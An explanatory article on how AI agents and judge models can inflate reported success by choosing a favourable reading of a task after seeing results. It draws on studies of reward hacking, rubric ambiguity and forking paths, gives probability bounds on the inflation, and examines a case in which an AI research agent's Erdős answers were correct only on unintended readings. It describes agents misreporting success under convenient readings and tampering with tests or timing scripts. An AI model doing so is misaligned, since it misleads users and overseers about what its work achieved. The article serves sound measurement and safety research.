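# Interpretive latitude and reward hacking when AI models grade their own work

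## What is interpretive latitude, and when does it become reward hacking?

Interpretive latitude is the range of interpretations that a fair-minded person would accept for the wording of a task or grading criterion. Most instructions to AI systems allow several. For example, "fix the bug" leaves open whether a workaround counts, and "summarise the main points" leaves open which points are the main ones. This is usually harmless, and a model that stopped to ask about every gap would be useless. It becomes a problem when whoever chooses the interpretation already knows how the answer turned out, because they can then choose one under which the answer succeeds.

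The problem matters more now that AI models do much of the grading of AI output. A judge model is a language model that grades a model's output. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe judge models as a cheap substitute for human graders that has spread from testing other models to student assignments, peer review and job applications. In self-evaluation, a model grades its own output or reports whether it succeeded.

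A judge model usually works from a rubric, a written list of criteria that are often weighted. *ExecRubrics* (2026) uses the standard scoring method, in which the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all positive weights. The calculation is mechanical, but the judge has to interpret what each criterion means for the particular answer. Someone also has to set a verdict rule that defines what counts as success, such as a score above 0.8 or a win over a rival answer.

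Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used for grading or training without doing what the measure was meant to capture. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $r^*(x,y)$ for what developers actually want from an output $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the reward they can measure. They call the difference, $r^* - \tilde r$, the proxy gap, and say reward hacking occurs when optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that maximise $\tilde r$ while $r^*$ gets worse. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) emphasises omissions in the measured objective, and notes that one can explain neglect of the omitted parts "without assuming a malicious agent". An objective that can be read in more than one way has this kind of omission, because it doesn't specify which reading is intended.

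### One edit, five readings

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "make this program faster" and supplies some inputs to time it on. The agent's edit keeps the outputs correct and cuts the mean running time on those inputs by 12%, but it raises the worst case, the longest running time on any of them, by 8%. Whether the agent succeeded depends on what "faster" means, and a reasonable user could have meant any of the following.

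| Reading of "faster" | What the edit did | Success? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean: the mean running time falls | down 12% | yes |
| Ten per cent: the mean running time falls by at least 10% | down 12% | yes |
| 1.25×: the program is at least 1.25 times as fast on average | about 1.14 times as fast | no |
| Worst case: the longest running time falls | up 8% | no |
| No regressions: no supplied input takes longer than before | at least one does | no |

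(The no-regressions verdict follows from the worst case. If the longest time went up, the input that now takes longest must have slowed down.)

All of these are reasonable readings. *Multi-level Code Optimization via Mixture of Prompts* (2026) counts a program as optimised if it is correct and at least 10% faster than the original. The 1.25× threshold comes from *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reports how many tasks an agent speeds up by at least that factor. Anyone who runs a service with a time limit on each request will care about the worst case. Regressions are also an ordinary risk. A change that helps one workload can slow others down, so *FormulaCode* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) times each edit on about 265 workloads on average.

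Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. A word is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. It is vague when it has one meaning with no clear boundary, as "tall" does. "Faster" is ambiguous because it can refer to the mean or the worst case, and vague because it sets no threshold, such as 10% or 25%. A rubric author who settles one of these may easily leave the other open.

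Closing the gap takes a surprising amount of specification. Each of the 32 tasks in Accelerate Bench specifies the workload, the outputs the program must still produce, the permitted edits, and when timing starts and stops. For the simulation program GROMACS, the measured time includes the simulation but not compilation. A separate verifier then times the submission on private inputs the agent has never seen, so the 12% in the example would not be enough to settle the result under these rules.

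Which model ranks higher still depends on the summary statistic. Claude Sonnet 5.5 saves a larger mean share of running time than Claude Opus 5.5 (67.4% to 59.4%), but Opus has the higher geometric mean speedup (3.94 to 3.83). Part of the gap in time saved comes from three Opus runs that the provider's safety system stopped and that Liu and colleagues count as failures; on the other 29 tasks, Opus saves 65.6%. FormulaCode reports a similar reversal among older models. The agent with the largest speedup over the original code ranked fourth of seven when Sehgal and colleagues compared the agents' edits with those of human experts.

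### Where a reading can enter late

After the answer exists, a person or model can choose an interpretation at three points: when the solver reports its result, when the judge applies a criterion, and when someone writes or edits the rubric after seeing outputs.

At the reporting stage, the agent has already seen the timings when it writes "done, 12% faster". Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested a similar situation with two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a classification task with two equally justified accuracy measures, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. Then they corrupted some test labels so that one measure came out lower than the other. A system that chose its measure by the score would have reported the higher one, and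 they found no evidence that either system did this. When the task description listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whichever measure the corruption had lowered. The logs show that it made this arbitrary choice while planning the study, before it had any results.

Test results did affect which finished run the systems selected. Luo and colleagues gave each system's internal scoring function five candidate studies, then reversed the test results so that the candidate with the best training and validation figures had the worst test figure. Agent Laboratory picked that candidate 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after. For The AI Scientist v2, the share fell from 82.0% to 31.5%. Choosing which run to report is not quite the same as choosing what a word means, so this finding bears on late readings only by analogy. It does show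 that results can influence one of a system's decisions without influencing another.

A judge model has to interpret a criterion before it can apply it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who asks a model for the most "qualified" candidate. The model picks a proxy for "qualified" and returns a name as though the word had no other meaning. The researchers accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful, but they object when the choice is hidden or displaces people's own deliberation.

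A rubric can also leave room for interpretation when each criterion is clear but their relative weights are not. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to the question of how to get to campus. Answer A names two travel options and mentions the cost. Answer B picks a single option and keeps to 12 words. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria, and each answer passes two. If the two criteria that A passes are weighted 0.35 each and the two that B passes are weighted 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. The rubric permits both weightings, so it doesn't determine a winner.

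Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for cases where a judge names a winner without support from the rubric and doesn't declare the weighting behind the choice. The term doesn't imply anything about the judge's intent. They also distinguish rubric support from agreement with the person whose opinion the rubric was meant to capture, since an unsupported verdict can still match that person's view.

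Late changes to the rubric itself are the best documented among people. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a model's attempts to extract named entities from tweets. Two of them required the entities to be proper nouns and at first failed any output with an exception. After seeing how the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

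Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift. The participants were finding out what they wanted, which doesn't look like cheating. Still, a pass rate under "most" measures something different from a pass rate under "all". Drift can also make a rubric harsher. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a training method that adds criteria as comparisons between outputs expose new errors, and many of these additions tighten the rubric, for instance by penalising needless detail.

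### Tampering, false reports and noise

Three other things can produce an undeserved success, and they need different remedies. One is tampering. Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking into four levels by what the model exploits: surface features such as length, shortcuts in place of real reasoning, the evaluator, and the environment. An agent that deleted the slowest input from the timing script would be exploiting the environment, where typical exploits include rewriting tests and altering logs. Late readings are closest to the evaluator level, which includes grading by rubric, but they don't require manipulating a judge or concealing errors, the usual examples at that level.

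A false report is a different problem, and there is separate evidence on it. If the agent claimed a 30% cut, the timings would show that the claim was false. With a late reading, every sentence in the report can be true, so checking the facts finds nothing wrong.

Finally, random judge noise is the variation when the same judge grades the same answer twice. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports it separately from disagreement between judges, which it measures as the spread among six judges on one answer. Averaging repeated gradings reduces noise but doesn't change how the judge interprets the task. In the example, a judge that goes by the mean would return ten successes in ten gradings, even though the worst case is still 8% slower. The same paper notes that a judge that gives everything 0.85 is very stable, so low noise doesn't show that the grades are right.

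### Forking paths

The idea that an honest choice can bias a result has its best-known statement in statistics. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, were writing about psychology papers that rested on a p-value below 0.05. Such a p-value carries a guarantee: if there is no real effect, the procedure will announce one at most 5% of the time. The guarantee covers the whole procedure, over all the data sets that might have turned up. Gelman and Loken write $y$ for the data, $\phi$ for the analyst's choices (which cases to exclude, which groups to compare) and $T$ for the resulting test, and distinguish four procedures:

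- a single fixed test, $T(y)$;
- a test picked from several possible ones before seeing the data, $T(y;\phi)$, with $\phi$ preregistered, that is, put on record in advance;
- one test, run once, where different data would have led to a different test, $T(y;\phi(y))$;
- fishing, which means running many tests and reporting the best.

Researchers accused of choosing among several analyses tend to reply that they ran only one. Gelman and Loken believe them, but argue that the problem remains if different data would have led them to run a different analysis. Their example is a study of whether Democrats' and Republicans' performance on a maths test depends on whether the questions concern health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, and so would an effect only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. A researcher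 who sees the pattern among men runs one test, on the men, in good faith, but would have tested the women if the pattern had appeared there instead. Each test alone has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the procedure's overall rate is higher because a chance pattern in either group can produce one.

Analysts may not notice that they are making a choice, because each step seems to follow from the theory given the data in hand, and they never consider the alternatives. American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), the published version of the essay, says that a single data-dependent test has "the same effect as if they had deliberately fished". This slightly overstates the size of the bias. Fishing biases results in the same direction but by at least as much, because it always reports the best result, while an honest analyst sometimes chooses an analysis that finds nothing.

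The same argument applies to grading with little change. Suppose the agent from the example moves on to a second program, where its edit raises the mean running time by 3% but cuts the worst case by 15%. It reports that the program is faster because the worst case improved. Both this report and the earlier one are true, and each uses an acceptable reading of "faster". But the agent has now counted a success whenever either figure improved, which is a much easier test than any one user set. The agent did not intend to deceive, and an inspector who read only one of the reports would find nothing to object to.

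AI models are easier to study than human researchers in one respect, because we can change the results and run the model again. Luo and colleagues in effect did this when they reversed the test scores. Gelman and Loken could see what a researcher did with the actual data, but had to argue about what the same researcher would have done with other data.

Gelman and Loken also note that multiplicity matters little when real differences are large and measurement is precise. An edit that made the program ten times faster on every input, for example, would pass all five readings. They have some sympathy for the researcher who answers "we found what we found". It is fine to report that the mean fell by 12% and the worst case rose by 8%, but choosing a reading after seeing the results undermines the further step of calling those figures a "success".

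The same edit and report are a success if the user meant the mean, but reward hacking if the user meant the worst case, because the agent has then scored well on a measure while worsening what the measure was meant to represent. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a single lucky reading is not yet reward hacking because nothing has optimised for it. It becomes reward hacking once the score is used to train the model or select answers, because the model can then gain by producing answers that pass on at least one reading.

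### Two success rates

Two numbers make this measurable. Intended-reading success is the share of answers that succeed under the intended reading, the one that the person who set the task had in mind or would confirm if asked. Any-reading success is the share that succeed under at least one acceptable reading. For $n$ tasks, let $R_i$ be the set of acceptable readings of task $i$, let $r_i^*$ be the intended one, and let $s_i(r)$ equal 1 if the answer succeeds under reading $r$ and 0 if it fails. Then

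$$\text{intended} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(r_i^*), \qquad \text{any} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{r \in R_i} s_i(r).$$

As long as the intended reading is among the acceptable ones, the any-reading rate is at least as high as the intended-reading rate. The gap between them, which is the quantity to measure, is the share of answers that fail what the user meant but pass on another acceptable reading. The faster program adds to the gap if its user meant the worst case, but not if its user meant the mean. The any-reading rate is also the highest success rate that an agent or judge can report while keeping to acceptable readings. A fishing agent reaches that maximum, while one that chooses in good faith will usually report a lower rate, and experiments are needed to measure how much lower.

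The intended reading, $r_i^*$, is the difficult term in the formula because often nobody wrote it down. The case of the two practitioners who relaxed their proper-noun rule suggests that it may never have been settled. One can ask the user afterwards, but a user who has already seen "12% faster" is also choosing a reading after learning the result.

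## How much success can the choice of reading produce in principle?

The gap between success under the intended reading and success under any acceptable reading depends on how many acceptable readings a task has, how easy each one is to pass, and how often they disagree about whether the same answer passes. Given assumptions about these, probability theory puts limits on the gap.

Suppose a task has $k$ acceptable readings, and an answer passes each of them with probability $p$. Suppose also that the readings are independent, so that the verdict under one gives no information about the verdict under another. The answer fails any given reading with probability $1-p$ and fails all of them with probability $(1-p)^k$, so it passes at least one with probability

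$$P(\text{any}) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $k = 5$ this is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. A grader who fixed the reading in advance would report 20%. The other 47 points come entirely from the choice of reading, since the answers are the same in both cases.

The relative gain is largest on hard tasks. At $p = 0.05$, five readings raise the success rate from 5% to 23%, more than a fourfold increase, while at $p = 0.9$ the rate can rise by at most ten percentage points.

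Real readings also differ in difficulty, and one lenient reading can raise the any-reading rate more than several strict ones. If 20% of answers pass under the intended reading and 60% pass under one independent alternative, the any-reading rate is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.4$, or 68%. Four independent alternatives as strict as the intended reading would raise the rate by about the same amount.

### Overlap and the worst case

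Independence is a strong assumption, because a very good answer tends to pass under every reading and a useless one tends to fail under all of them. A simple way to allow for this is to suppose that half of all answers get the same verdict whichever reading the grader picks, and that the readings are independent for the other half. Choice has no effect on the first half, where 20% pass. In the second half 67% can pass, so the overall rate is

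$$0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.672 = 0.436,$$

or 44%. This is what about 2.6 independent readings would give. The overlap also sets a ceiling. However many readings the grader adds, the rate can't exceed 60%, because four-fifths of the first half fail under all of them.

Overlap can also be lower than independence implies. If edits to a program usually trade average speed against worst-case speed, an edit that fails one reading is more likely than usual to pass the other. The extreme case is one where no answer passes more than one reading. The chances then simply add up, which gives the union bound:

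$$P(\text{any}) \le kp.$$

This holds for any pattern of overlap, because adding the separate pass rates counts every successful answer at least once. The table compares the three cases for $p = 0.2$.

| Readings | Half of answers unaffected by the choice | Independent readings | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 34% | 49% | 60% |
| 5 | 44% | 67% | 100% |
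| 10 | 55% | 89% | 100% |

With five readings and $p = 0.2$, the union bound is useless because it is 100%. It is much more informative when success is rare. At $p = 0.01$, the bound for five readings is 5%, close to the 4.9% that independent readings would give.

### Counting the choice in bits

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use the union bound to study analysts who pick their next analysis after seeing earlier results. They measure the freedom to choose in bits. It takes $b$ bits to specify one option out of $2^b$, so a late choice of $b$ bits can multiply the pass rate by at most $2^b$:

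$$P(\text{pass on the chosen reading}) \le 2^b p.$$

One late yes-or-no decision, such as whether a workaround counts as a fix, can at most double the pass rate. Three such decisions allow eight readings, so they can raise the pass rate at most eightfold. Choosing among five readings takes about 2.3 bits.

A grader may have many possible readings, but the results may only slightly affect which one it chooses. Dwork and colleagues cover this case with max-information, which for a choice of reading is the base-2 logarithm of the largest factor by which knowing the results can multiply the probability of any particular choice. If the max-information is $b$ bits, the same factor of $2^b$ applies, even when the number of possible readings is much larger.

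### A grader who is only sometimes generous

A grader who always finds the favourable reading is an extreme case. Suppose instead that the grader does so with probability $q$, and otherwise applies a reading chosen without regard to the result. If $q$ is the same for every answer, the reported success rate is

$$\text{reported} = \text{intended} + q\,(\text{any} - \text{intended}).$$

With five independent readings and $q = 0.25$, the reported rate is $20 + 0.25 \times 47$, or about 32%, so a grader who is strict three times out of four can still raise the rate by more than half. With the half-overlap from before, the reported rate is 26%.

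This example also shows why max-information is useful. Suppose that, when not being generous, the grader picks one of the five readings at random. Each reading then has a 20% chance of being selected overall. If only one reading passes, its chance of being selected is 25% plus a fifth of the remaining 75%, or 40%. Knowing the results can therefore at most double the probability of a given choice, so the max-information is one bit and the pass rate can't exceed 40%. The actual rate is 32%, and the union bound over five readings allows up to 100%.

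The calculation doesn't work well in reverse. A reported rate of 32% could come from a grader who has five independent readings to choose from and is generous a quarter of the time, or from one who is always generous but has only two or three overlapping readings. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the any-reading rate separately.

### Choosing the best score

Suppose the grader can no longer choose a reading separately for each answer and must apply one reading to a whole set of 100 tasks, but may choose it after seeing the pass rates under all five. If the long-run pass rate is 20% under every reading, and the tasks are independent, the measured rate under any one reading has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/100}$, or 4 percentage points. The grader can use this variation to raise the reported pass rate by picking the reading that happened to do best on these tasks.

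A standard bound limits this gain. Let $X_1, \dots, X_K$ be the amounts by which the $K$ scores differ from their long-run averages. Assume that each is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$, which means that $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X_i}] \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every $\lambda$. In words, large deviations are no more likely than this normal-type limit allows. A short proof in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) starts from the fact that the exponential of the largest deviation can't exceed the sum of all the exponentials. For any $\lambda > 0$,

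$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i X_i\right] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda X_i}\right] \le \frac{\ln K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln K}/\sigma$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i X_i\right] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}.$$

With $K = 5$ and $\sigma = 4$ points, the bound is 7.2 points, so the best of the five pass rates will average at most about 27%. (This treats the pass rates as normally distributed; for pass-or-fail data, the sub-Gaussian parameter can be slightly larger than the standard deviation.) The bound holds even if the scores aren't independent.

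The bound is loose when there are few readings. For five independent normal scores, the expected gain is $1.16\sigma$, or 4.7 points. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study AI systems that propose changes to their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best on a small test set. They make the same point for four candidate versions, where the bound is $1.67\sigma$ and the true value is $1.03\sigma$. Their model splits the error in each score into a part that all candidates share and a part specific to each. The shared part doesn't affect which candidate scores highest, so selection exploits only the specific part. The same is true of readings, so if five normal scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the expected gain falls from 4.7 points to 3.3.

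A larger set of tasks reduces this kind of gain, because $\sigma$ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. With 10,000 tasks instead of 100, the bound falls from 7.2 points to 0.7. Hu and Tang saw a similar pattern in a preregistered study, where the final selected score exceeded accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 points when the loop used 16 items for selection, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. Adding tasks doesn't reduce the gain when the grader can choose a reading for each answer separately. In the opening example, the any-reading rate is 67% with either 100 or 10,000 tasks.

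### Russo and Zou's bound

The term $\ln K$ treats all graders with $K$ readings alike, including those who barely look at the scores. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, replace it with a measure of how much the choice depends on the scores. Write $\phi_i$ for the score under reading $i$, $\mu_i$ for its long-run average, and $T$ for the reading the grader chooses. If each $\phi_i - \mu_i$ is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$, then

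$$\left|\mathbb{E}[\phi_T - \mu_T]\right| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\phi)}.$$

Here $I(T;\phi)$ is the mutual information between the choice and the full set of scores, which is how much knowing the scores reduces uncertainty about the choice, on average. In the formula, it is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

To prove the bound, let $\Delta_i$ be the average amount by which $\phi_i$ exceeds $\mu_i$ when the grader picks reading $i$. This is how far the choice shifts the reading's expected score. If the score is sub-Gaussian, a shift of that size requires the choice to carry at least $\Delta_i^2/2\sigma^2$ nats of information. Averaging over the possible choices gives $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_T^2] \le 2\sigma^2 I(T;\phi)$. The bound follows because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares.

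For $K = 5$ and $\sigma = 4$ points, the result depends on how the grader chooses:

- A grader who picks the reading in advance, or by rolling a die, uses no information about the scores, so the bound is zero.
- Suppose the grader takes the best score a quarter of the time and otherwise picks one of the five at random. If the scores are independent and have the same distribution, the mutual information is about 0.105 nats and the bound is 1.8 points. For normal scores the actual gain is 1.2 points.
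- A grader who picks at random between the top two scores uses $\ln(5/2)$ nats, for a bound of 5.4 points.
- A grader who always takes the best score uses $\ln 5$ nats, which brings back the original 7.2 points.

The bound can overstate the bias. Russo and Zou describe an analyst who uses one score to decide which of several other, unrelated scores to report. The choice carries a lot of information about the first score but none about the reported one, so there is no bias.

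Mutual information also controls only the average error. It is a poor guide to rare events because a grader can ignore the results most of the time and occasionally exploit them heavily. Dwork and colleagues point out that one bit of mutual information can raise the probability of a one-in-a-thousand event to about 5%. One bit of max-information can at most double it, to 0.2%.

A more serious limitation for grading is that the bound compares the chosen score with the long-run average under the *same* reading. The user cares about the intended reading. The full difference has two parts:

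$$\phi_T - \mu_{\text{intended}} = (\phi_T - \mu_T) + (\mu_T - \mu_{\text{intended}}).$$

Russo and Zou's result limits the average of the first part, luck, but does not limit the second, leniency. A grader who always uses the most lenient reading makes no use of the scores, so the mutual information and the bound are both zero. If that reading passes 60% of answers and the intended one passes 20%, the grader still overstates success by 40 percentage points. Testing on new tasks wouldn't expose this, because the lenient reading would pass 60% of those too.

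### Several answers and several readings

AI systems often generate several answers and submit one that a grader accepts. This helps if the grader sticks to the intended reading. With five independent answers that each have a 20% chance of success, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. The arithmetic is the same as for five readings of one answer, but here a success means that an answer is correct under the intended reading.

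When the grader is also free to choose among five independent readings, there are 25 chances to find a pass, and the probability that at least one turns up is $1 - 0.8^{25}$, or 99.6%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how often the submitted answer is actually correct. Let $s$ be the probability that the grader accepts an answer, and $a$ the probability that an answer is both acceptable to the grader and correct. If the system generates $N$ independent answers and submits one of the accepted ones at random, the probability of submitting a correct answer is

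$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The term in brackets is the chance that the grader accepts at least one answer, and $a/s$ is the share of accepted answers that are correct. If "correct" means success under the intended reading, the running example has $a = 0.2$ and $s = 0.672$.

| Answers generated | Reported success, any reading | Intended-reading success of the submitted answer | Intended-reading success if the grader fixes that reading |
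|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 89% | 27% | 36% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 30% | 67% |
| No limit | 100% | 30% | 100% |

The free choice of reading therefore inflates the reported rate. It also removes most of the benefit of generating more answers, because the grader can no longer tell which ones are good. However many answers the system generates, the share that succeed under the intended reading can't exceed $0.2/0.672$, or 30%.

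These figures assume that every task is equally hard, which Iyengar shows can be misleading. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average solve rate of 27% on problems from the MATH benchmark, which on that assumption would imply 96% coverage after ten tries. The measured solve rates for individual problems imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Extra answers may also do more harm than good if accepting a bad one has serious consequences. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models coding systems whose unit tests sometimes pass faulty programs. When the penalty for a false success is four times the reward for a real one, the best number of attempts is five or fewer for all four models studied, even if computation is free.

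### A simulation from psychology

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns human researchers. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect, so every statistically significant result was false. They left up to four choices open and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant at the usual 5% threshold. Any-reading success uses the same "any" rule. Each rate comes from 15,000 simulated samples, each starting with 20 observations per group.

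The last column of the table converts each rate into the number of independent 5% tests that would produce it, using the formula at the start of this section.

| Choices left open | False-positive rate | Equivalent number of independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| A. Which outcome to report: either of two measures with a correlation of 0.5, or their average | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| B. Whether to add 10 observations per group if the first test finds nothing | 7.7% | 1.6 |
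| C. Whether to control for gender, or to look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% | 2.4 |
| D. Whether to compare all three conditions or only two of them | 12.6% | 2.6 |
| A and B | 14.4% | 3.0 |
| A, B and C | 30.9% | 7.2 |
| All four | 60.7% | 18 |

Together, the four choices make a false finding more likely than not, though none looks alarming alone. The product of their separate equivalent numbers in the last column is about 19, close to the 18 for the combination, so the choices roughly add up when measured in bits. A stricter threshold lowers the combined rate but raises its ratio to the nominal rate. At the 1% level, the combined rate is 21.5%, more than 21 times the nominal rate, compared with 12 times at the 5% level.

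Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show how innocent the result can look. They reported that students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their dates of birth, than students who heard a control song ($p = 0.040$). Every statement in the report was true, but it didn't mention a third song, many other measures, or that the researchers had checked the results after every ten or so participants. It also included only the analysis that adjusted for the age of each participant's father. Without that adjustment, $p$ was 0.33.

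In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated a wider range of 12 such strategies and found that false positives rose less when the options overlapped. Choosing among ten uncorrelated outcomes gave a false-positive rate of roughly 40%, as the independence formula predicts. Choosing among seven versions of a test for the same difference between two groups gave only about 7.5%, where seven independent tests would have given 30%. Returns also diminished when a simulated researcher tried one strategy after another. Excluding outliers added 10 percentage points to the error rate by itself, but only 3.5 as the last of several steps. Larger samples did not lower the error rate from choosing among outcomes.

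The analogy with grading has limits. In these simulations, the chance of success starts at 5% and every success is false, whereas an AI system's answers often succeed under the intended reading. The acceptable readings of a task may also overlap much more, or much less, than the statistical tests do.

### What the formulas cannot supply

Every result above requires knowing how many readings are truly acceptable and how far they overlap, neither of which can be derived mathematically. If the intended reading passes 20% of answers, the any-reading rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, depending on those two inputs.

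The raw number of options can be a poor guide to how much success an agent can gain by choosing among them. Carp (2012), in *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, identified ten steps in the analysis of a brain-imaging experiment, each with two to four options in common use. Together they allowed 6,912 analyses, or nearly 13 bits of choice. The union bound is useless at that size, and some of the results were fairly consistent across analyses. Readings can also be nested. In the faster-program example, any edit that makes the program 1.25 times as fast on average also meets the 10% reading and the plain mean reading, so the three readings together give the agent no more chances than the plain mean reading alone.

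Overlap is easier to measure once there is a list of readings. An evaluator can grade the same answers under every reading on the list and count how often the verdicts differ. But someone has to decide which readings to include, and adding one far-fetched but lenient reading can raise the any-reading rate more than adding several sensible ones. A person who compiles the list after seeing the answers can also choose readings based on those answers.

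Simmons and colleagues rejected, for similar reasons, a statistical correction that would hold researchers with more freedom to a stricter significance threshold. They argued that with so many ambiguous choices "it is unclear which and how many of them contribute" to a given finding. Without an explicit rule for each choice and each combination of choices, researchers would also get to choose the size of the correction.

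## How much has it produced where answers could be checked?

To measure the gap between success under at least one reading of a task and success under the intended reading, someone has to judge the same answers by both standards. This is nearly possible in mathematics, where experts can decide whether a proof is valid and, separately, whether it answers the question the problem's writer meant to ask. In data analysis, the intended reading is usually harder to establish, but researchers can run an AI agent many times on the same data under different instructions and compare its estimates with its conclusions.

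### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects problems the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in his papers and marks each one as open or solved. For *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave the 700 problems still marked open in December 2025 to Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model.

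Aletheia's own verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, passed 212 answers. Human mathematicians graded these and could give 200 of them a definite mark. They set the other 12 aside as ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
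| Correct, and an answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

If all 63 technically correct answers count as correct on at least one reading, the success rate on that measure was about 4.8 times the rate on the intended reading, or 25 percentage points higher. The 12 ambiguous answers could change the ratio to 3.0 if all of them answered the intended question, or to 5.8 if all of them were correct only on some other reading.

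Suppose the intended reading passes 6.5% of answers. Under the theory, raising that to 31.5% would take between five and six equally strict, independent readings, or one independent alternative that passes 27%. One lenient alternative is more plausible here, because the unintended readings often made the problem trivial.

Still, the verifier's passes overstated Aletheia's success mainly because the verifier missed mistakes, and less because of how Aletheia interpreted the problems. Of the 187 gradable answers that the verifier passed but that missed the intended question, 137 were simply wrong.

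Establishing the intended reading also took a lot of work. Feng and colleagues found that checking proofs took less effort than finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the problem Erdős had in mind. The count was substantially higher than 13 before this last check, and the number of apparently new solutions included in it fell from nine to four.

Graders also had some room to interpret "correct". Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to Erdős-1051, which at one step appealed to "standard comparison theorems". Four accepted this as standard enough, but one thought it too loose to count as a proof, and they still disagreed after discussing it. The team eventually used the output of a different run.

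### Why 50 is an upper bound

We shouldn't attribute all 50 off-target answers to interpretive latitude, and we have even less reason to attribute them all to interpretations chosen late.

Most of the 50 arose because Aletheia received only the problem statements, without the definitions set out on Bloom's site. It would therefore confuse, for example, additive convolution with Dirichlet convolution (two different ways of combining sequences), or strong completeness with weak completeness. Both interpretations are valid in general, so the agent had real latitude, but a reader of the site would have known which one was meant. Supplying the definitions would probably have removed many of the 50.

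In other cases, a copying error or omission, on the website or in Erdős's own papers, had made the stated problem too easy. An agent that solves such a problem as written hasn't exploited loose wording, since the wording may have only one sensible meaning.

The study doesn't show that Aletheia chose its interpretations after finding out which ones it could prove. It may have settled on one reading of each term at the start, which would produce the same 50 answers.

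However, the verifier could have had a similar effect to choosing an interpretation late. A misreading that makes a problem trivial also makes a valid proof easy to write, and valid proofs are more likely to pass. The 212 answers that passed would then contain a larger share of convenient misreadings than the original 700, even if Aletheia fixed every reading in advance. Measuring this effect would require knowing how often Aletheia misread the 488 problems whose answers the verifier rejected.

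### Erdős-75: a correct answer to a misprinted question

Erdős-75 is a good example of a flawed statement because the mathematics was not trivial. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. A colouring of a graph gives joined points different colours. The problem is whether some graph needs $\aleph_1$ colours (the smallest uncountable number) even though its finite pieces are sparse, meaning that for every $\epsilon > 0$, any large enough piece with $n$ points contains more than $n^{1-\epsilon}$ points with no lines between them.

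Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem provides a graph that needs $\aleph_1$ colours overall, but in which a piece with $n$ points needs at most about $\log_2\log_2 n + 3$. Points of the same colour are never joined, so the most common colour in the piece gives an unjoined set of at least

$$\frac{n}{\log_2\log_2 n + 3}$$

points. For large $n$ this exceeds $n^{1-\epsilon}$, because the double logarithm grows more slowly than any power of $n$. A different internal model proved a stronger version that Erdős had also asked about, in which the unjoined set must be a fixed fraction of the piece. Its proof gives at least a quarter of the points.

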